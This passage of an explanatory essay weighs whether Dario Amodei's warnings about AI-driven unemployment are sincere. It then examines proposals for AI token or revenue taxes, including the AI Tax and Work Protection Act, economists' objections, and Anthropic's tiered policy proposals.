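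In September he called for AI development to slow down, but his reason was safety. He argued in PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) that even "an extra year or two" would help researchers make advanced models safer. The same month he told CBS that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks, a quote CBS News used in the headline of *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

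In December, Amodei may have begun citing jobs as a reason to slow AI down. On the 6th, he wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor the US industry should pause alone, but that they should join a verifiable global pause that included China. The next day, EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026) paraphrased him as saying that risks to employment might limit how fast AI is introduced. A Chinese report, 格隆汇's *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026), says more strongly that deployment may need to slow because of those risks. Neither report quotes him on jobs, and AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), a Reuters account of the post, mentions only safety. If the stronger version is accurate, his position has changed considerably since May 2025, when he told Axios "you can't just step in front of the train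 and stop it" and could only hope to steer it.

Lichtenberg suggests that Amodei may have softened his tone in May because new evidence changed his mind, or because the "bloodbath" message had become too damaging while Anthropic was fighting a lawsuit involving the Pentagon and facing difficult regulatory questions. Plans to sell shares are another possible explanation. By early June both Anthropic and OpenAI had announced moves towards IPOs, and in May Altman had also become more optimistic about jobs.

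Amodei's statements later that year don't fit the IPO explanation well. A chief executive trying to reassure investors would have stayed reassuring until the shares were sold in November, but Amodei spoke again of lasting job loss in June, and in September he asked the whole industry to slow down. The setting may better explain his reassuring tone in May. He was speaking next to the head of a large bank at an event about selling AI to financial firms, where few speakers would choose to dwell on mass layoffs.

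### Testing the explanations

The table sets out roughly what Amodei and Anthropic would do under four explanations of the warning.

| Explanation | Amodei's tone | A tax on his own firm | Findings that undercut him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Changes to suit customers and investors | Opposes it, or backs it only while it is unlikely to pass | Buries them, unless candour helps sales |
| Excluding rivals | Stays alarming while governments write rules | Backs it only if rivals suffer more | Buries them |
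| Sincere error | Changes with the evidence, perhaps slowly | Backs it | Publishes them |
| Sincere foresight | Changes with the evidence | Backs it | Publishes them |

His tone somewhat supports the marketing explanation, but mostly because of one appearance in May 2026. His call for a slowdown is harder to explain as marketing, since it would delay the products Anthropic sells. The call better fits the explanation that he wants to exclude rivals, because slowing everyone down would help a company near the front stay there. However, Anthropic also announced steps that slow its own work, according to AsiaOne, though one of them, a wait before it uses new models to help build their successors, lasts only 14 days.

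Amodei's support for a tax on AI companies is harder to reconcile with either cynical explanation. He raised the idea in the original interview, said it was "obviously" not in his economic interest, and returned to taxes on "relevant companies" in June 2026. But he gives up very little by endorsing a tax that Congress isn't about to pass, and doing so makes him look public-spirited. Lobbying for a particular bill with a specified rate would be much stronger evidence of sincerity.

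Anthropic's research is the best evidence that the warning was not deliberate hype. The company published McCrory's finding that AI had not raised unemployment among exposed workers, which Fortune covered under the headline *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A company using fear of job losses to advertise itself would have little reason to pay economists to weaken that fear. The finding was less damaging than the headline suggests, because Amodei had already written that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. It may even have been useful to Anthropic, since a company blamed for unemployment has reason to show that there is little of it.

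Together, these points make a purely cynical warning unlikely. The most realistic explanation is probably a mixture of belief and self-interest. People who expect AI to transform the economy are more likely to start AI companies, and once they do, some of their money and status depend on being right. Amodei could be completely sincere and still be too slow to notice evidence against his prediction.

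Even if Amodei is sincere, it is almost impossible to tell from his behavior whether he is right, because people who believe a wrong prediction act much like people who believe a correct one. Altman apparently believed his own prediction about entry-level jobs, but he got the timing wrong.

### Why motive doesn't settle the forecast

Amodei's forecast could be true even if he had a selfish motive for making it, but the motive affects how much anyone should learn from his warning. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the forecast is right, and believes Amodei would issue the warning 90% of the time if it were right and 30% of the time if it were wrong. Hearing the warning should raise that person's estimate to 25%. If Amodei would issue it 90% of the time either way, because it helps sell software, the estimate should stay at 10%. Proof that he was only advertising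 would therefore be a reason to ignore the warning, but it wouldn't make the forecast less likely than it seemed before he spoke. The same reasoning applies to Huang, who would probably be optimistic about jobs whether or not the facts justified it.

Amodei sees Anthropic's models before the public does, so his opinion of what AI will soon be able to do deserves some weight even from people who distrust his motives. But his forecast also depends on how quickly firms adopt AI, how much more customers buy when prices fall, and where displaced workers go. Running an AI lab gives him much less of an advantage on those questions, and Anthropic's economists are more cautious about them than he is.

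## The token tax: how it would work and what it would raise

A token is the unit of text in which AI models process language, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. Providers count the tokens that go into and come out of a model, and commonly charge business customers per million tokens. An op-ed in The American Prospect calling for an AI tax points out that providers already keep these counts, so a government could base a tax on them.

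Amodei suggested a "token tax" to Axios. Each time an AI company earns money from the use of its model, the government could take about 3% of that money and have it "redistributed in some way". He didn't say who would receive it. Despite its name, the tax would be based on revenue rather than the number of tokens. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists an AI revenue tax and a token tax as separate options.

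OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable, so according to Ramzanali they pay no federal corporate income tax. A tax on revenue has the advantage of collecting money from them anyway, though a company making heavy losses would pay the same 3% rate as one making large profits.

### What 3% would raise

The last column of the table divides the proceeds among the 9.8 million extra people who would be out of work if unemployment reached 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range.

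| AI revenue in a year | Tax at 3% | Per extra unemployed person |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $300 million | $31 |
| $100 billion | $3 billion | $310 |
| $1 trillion | $30 billion | $3,100 |
| $6.7 trillion | $200 billion | $20,000 |
| $33 trillion | $1 trillion | $102,000 |

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion. The tax would raise about $600 million on that revenue. AI revenue would have to grow enormously before the tax could support large numbers of unemployed people.

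Axios wrote that the tax could raise "trillions of dollars" if AI advances as fast as Amodei expects, but didn't say over how long. Raising $1 trillion a year would take about $33 trillion of annual AI revenue, more than the whole US economy produced in 2025. Raising $2 trillion over ten years, the period Congress normally uses for tax estimates, is less far-fetched, but AI revenue would have to average $6.7 trillion a year. If the economy grew by 10% a year, as in the future Amodei described, that would be about 12% of its output over the decade. "Trillions" is therefore conceivable as a ten-year total, but only in something like the boom he described.

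A deeper problem is that the tax depends on the price of AI, not on the value of the work it replaces. Suppose a firm replaces a junior analyst on $60,000 a year with AI services costing $10,000. Amodei's tax brings in $300. The government loses about $9,200 in Social Security and Medicare taxes, plus the analyst's income tax. It gets some of this back if the firm's profits rise, but the token tax covers very little of the loss, and covers less as AI gets cheaper.

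Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has proposed a higher rate of 10%, with the money held in reserve for displaced workers. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026), that rate roughly matches what employers pay in payroll taxes. But it would apply to the AI bill rather than the salary, so it would raise only $1,000 in the analyst's case.

### Charging by the token

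In May 2026 Mark Cuban proposed taxing tokens directly, at less than 50 cents per million. A flat charge like this raises the price of cheap models by the largest percentage. At illustrative prices of $10 per million tokens for a powerful model and 25 cents for a basic one, a 50-cent charge would add 5% to the powerful model's price and triple the basic model's. Amodei's 3% would add 30 cents to the powerful model's price and less than a cent to the basic model's, if the providers passed it on in full.

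Small differences in a per-token rate also make a large difference to the tax. Mallory McMorrow, then running for the Senate in Michigan, proposed a token tax that the newsletter describes as "a fraction of a cent per token". Even a tenth of a cent per token would be $1,000 per million tokens, a hundred times the price of the more expensive model above. Cuban's ceiling is one twenty-thousandth of a cent per token, or 50 cents per million.

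David Friedman, in a reply to Cuban that The AI Daily Brief summarises, objected that tokens are a poor measure of value, since a million of them could produce either spam or expert legal analysis. Models also divide text differently, and Mandarin can take two to three times as many tokens as English, so two customers could pay different taxes for the same work. Friedman also argued that token prices had fallen about 200-fold a year for two years. At that rate, the $10 model would cost 5 cents a year later, and Cuban's maximum charge would be ten times its price.

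A tax set as a percentage of revenue avoids most of these problems, because the tax falls when the price does. Neither version deals with Friedman's last objection, that American firms would switch to foreign providers to escape the tax. The government could tax all sales to American customers, wherever the provider is based, but it would then have to collect from companies abroad.

### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

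Representative Greg Casar of Texas and two fellow Democrats introduced a version of the token tax in the U.S. Congress on 6 August 2026, as the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (H.R. 10044). It would tax companies that develop large AI models, sell access to them or modify them, with exclusions for some research and nonprofit uses. According to PRIA's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, each company would pay the larger of 2% of the market value of the tokens it processes and 3% of what it earns from AI services, including certain dealings with related companies.

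Because the rate on revenue is higher, the token calculation matters only when a company's tokens are worth more than 1.5 times its AI revenue. A company with $10 billion of AI revenue would normally owe $300 million. If it also served many people for free, and all its tokens were worth $20 billion, it would owe $400 million. This assumes that free use counts. PRIA refers to tokens processed, but Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) refers to tokens sold, which would presumably exclude free use.

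In a New York Times interview, reprinted as MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026), Casar gave a different reason for the two calculations. He wanted to stop companies "gaming the system" by changing the definition of a token. The bill also avoids the main fault of Cuban's charge, since it taxes the value of tokens rather than their number.

The 2% and 3% rates (also reported in Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*) apply while unemployment is 5% or less, and rise when it goes higher. The bill measures unemployment with U-4, which adds to the official count people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is none for them. U-4 is usually only a few tenths of a point above the official rate, which was 4.0% in November 2026, so the starting rates would apply today.

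Open-weight models need a separate rule because anyone can download and run them, often without paying the developer. Under the bill, a company that uses such a model to reduce workforce costs pays the tax itself. This could be hard to enforce, because dismissals leave a record but a firm that stops advertising junior posts, as Amodei expects firms to do first, can say it never needed to fill them.

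All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. The name recalls the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of people in the 1930s. The new agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people in 17 fields, including childcare, housing and infrastructure. The jobs would have to be at least 30 hours a week, with health insurance and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the fund could go to training.

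If each job cost $60,000 a year, $300 million would pay for 5,000 of them. A million jobs would cost $60 billion, and a 3% tax would need $2 trillion of AI revenue to raise that much. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argues that the tax will pay for a response if Silicon Valley is right that AI will replace millions of jobs, and will raise little if it is wrong. The rising rate helps pay for a response, but the fund could still fall well short if AI replaces many workers cheaply.

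The House referred the bill to two committees, Education and Workforce and Ways and Means. Representative Ro Khanna joined the sponsors on 20 August, and PRIA records no roll-call votes. The bill is very unlikely to pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, when it would lapse. Senator Mark Kelly, another Democrat, introduced a competing bill in September that would tax AI and digital advertising to pay for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits (Bramwell, 2026, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*). Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, wants a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give the public shares in them.

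### The economists' dispute

Many economists who accept that AI may require new taxes still object to taxing its use by businesses. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) would tax tokens only in final consumption. They would tax a family's use of a chatbot to plan a holiday but exempt a law firm's use of the same chatbot to review contracts, because the firm is using it as an input to production.

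Their reason is that a tax on inputs pushes firms towards more expensive ways of working. Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it and $98 when AI does it. A 3% tax raises the cost of AI to $100.94, so the firm uses the person. The task now costs $2 more, and the government collects nothing. The example assumes, though, that the person could have found other work worth $100. If the person would otherwise have been unemployed for a long time, keeping the job may well be worth the extra $2.

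Korinek and Lockwood think a token tax makes most sense once AI has displaced much human labour but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Wage taxes would then raise little, and consumption taxes would have to replace them. If autonomous AI systems later used a growing share of resources for their own purposes, taxes on human consumption would miss much of the economy, and governments would need to tax AI capital directly. They also accept that a token tax could steer developers towards tools that help workers instead of replacing them, but only while human labour still has substantial economic value.

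Amodei's proposal doesn't exempt businesses. Exempting them would remove much of Anthropic's revenue from the tax, since Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. A value-added tax would make up for this by taxing what those businesses charge their own customers, such as a law firm's bill to its client, but the United States doesn't have one.

Casar answers that discouraging automation is part of the purpose. He told the Times that the country should give workers time and remove the incentives to automate jobs. He also prefers an AI tax to a higher corporate tax because AI use would grow along with unemployment, while profits may be unrelated to AI.

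Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, a post for the Tax Policy Center, reply that slowing AI conflicts with raising revenue, because a tax high enough to reduce AI use sharply leaves less use to tax. At 2% or 3%, Casar's tax is probably too low at first to save many jobs. If unemployment pushed the rate up, the tax would discourage more automation, but each increase would add less to the jobs fund.

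They would rather tax capital income more effectively, because much of the gain from AI is likely to go to investors. They cite projections in which AI improves the federal budget but, even in the most optimistic case, debt rises from 101% of GDP today to about 126% by 2056. Debt falls most when workers lose their jobs to AI and the gains go to the wealthy. Taxing those gains at ordinary rates would bring debt below its present share of GDP. A narrow tax on AI is unlikely to do that.

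The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to taxing AI at all. In *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*, its director of tax policy studies, Michel (2026), argues that AI raises workers' pay by making them more productive, as spreadsheets did for accountants, so a tax on AI would hurt the people it is meant to help. Michel also points out that labour's share of national income has stayed around 70% for almost a century, and that wages and capital income both face top federal rates of about 40%. The stable labour share is good evidence that machines have not been impoverishing workers so far, but Amodei argues that AI will differ from earlier machines.

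Michel's point about tax rates is more disputed. Ramzanali, who publicly supported Casar's bill, writes that current law taxes capital more lightly than labour, and about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labour. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) notes that workers pay tax on their wages every year, while an investor whose AI shares rise in value owes no tax on the gain until selling them. Companies can also deduct the cost of equipment faster than the equipment wears out. Korinek and Lockwood add that if a company borrows to buy the equipment and also deducts the interest, the effective tax on the investment can be negative.

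Michel counts taxes on company profits and on shareholders together, and regards immediate deductions as equal treatment. But the top rates he cites are a poor guide to what a firm pays when it chooses between a machine and a person. Osmonbekov reports that Bill Gates, who supports a token tax, has argued that the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". Changing the deductions would be the more direct remedy, and Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that ITEP recommends doing so. A token tax would also fall on AI that helps people do their jobs.

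### What Anthropic proposed in June 2026

Anthropic no longer puts the token tax near the front of its proposals. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets out responses to three levels of unemployment, and a longer policy framework gives the details (Anthropic, 2026).

At about 5% unemployment, Anthropic recommends wage insurance, which temporarily tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. American evidence suggests this gets more people back to work, but Anthropic acknowledges that Canadian and German studies are less encouraging. It also proposes tax credits for firms that move workers into substantially different roles when they adopt AI, while warning that such credits can prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud.

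Anthropic would also extend to more people the investment accounts that the federal government now opens for newborns, starting with young adults entering work and people in occupations exposed to AI. The accounts can currently hold only index funds, but Anthropic would let them hold shares in AI companies. The accounts would grow too slowly to help anyone who loses a job soon.

At about 10%, the priority becomes longer unemployment insurance that starts automatically. This does little for a graduate who has never had a job, because eligibility generally depends on past earnings. Anthropic therefore proposes monthly payments that would also cover new entrants who can't find work after a documented search. At this level it would also support rules to make firms displace workers more slowly, provided the rules applied to every firm.

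Taxes on AI appear only at the third level, when unemployment exceeds historical peaks. Anthropic lists levies on tokens, computing power or revenue as possible sources of money, alongside higher capital gains taxes and broad consumption taxes. The money could pay for a universal basic income, much larger capital accounts or a public fund that invests in AI. But the company writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies for this scenario". Amodei took a stronger position when he told Axios that a 3% tax would be "a reasonable solution to the problem".

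The threshold for that third level is very high. The highest monthly unemployment rate since the Second World War was 14.8%, in April 2020, and even the extreme scenario in the model Anthropic published, with 11.9% unemployment, would not reach the threshold. Casar's tax would apply even at today's unemployment rate, starting a year after the bill became law. Anthropic has meanwhile committed $350 million, with $200 million for economic policy research and $150 million for an early-career fellowship programme. A 3% tax on $12 billion of revenue would raise about the same amount.
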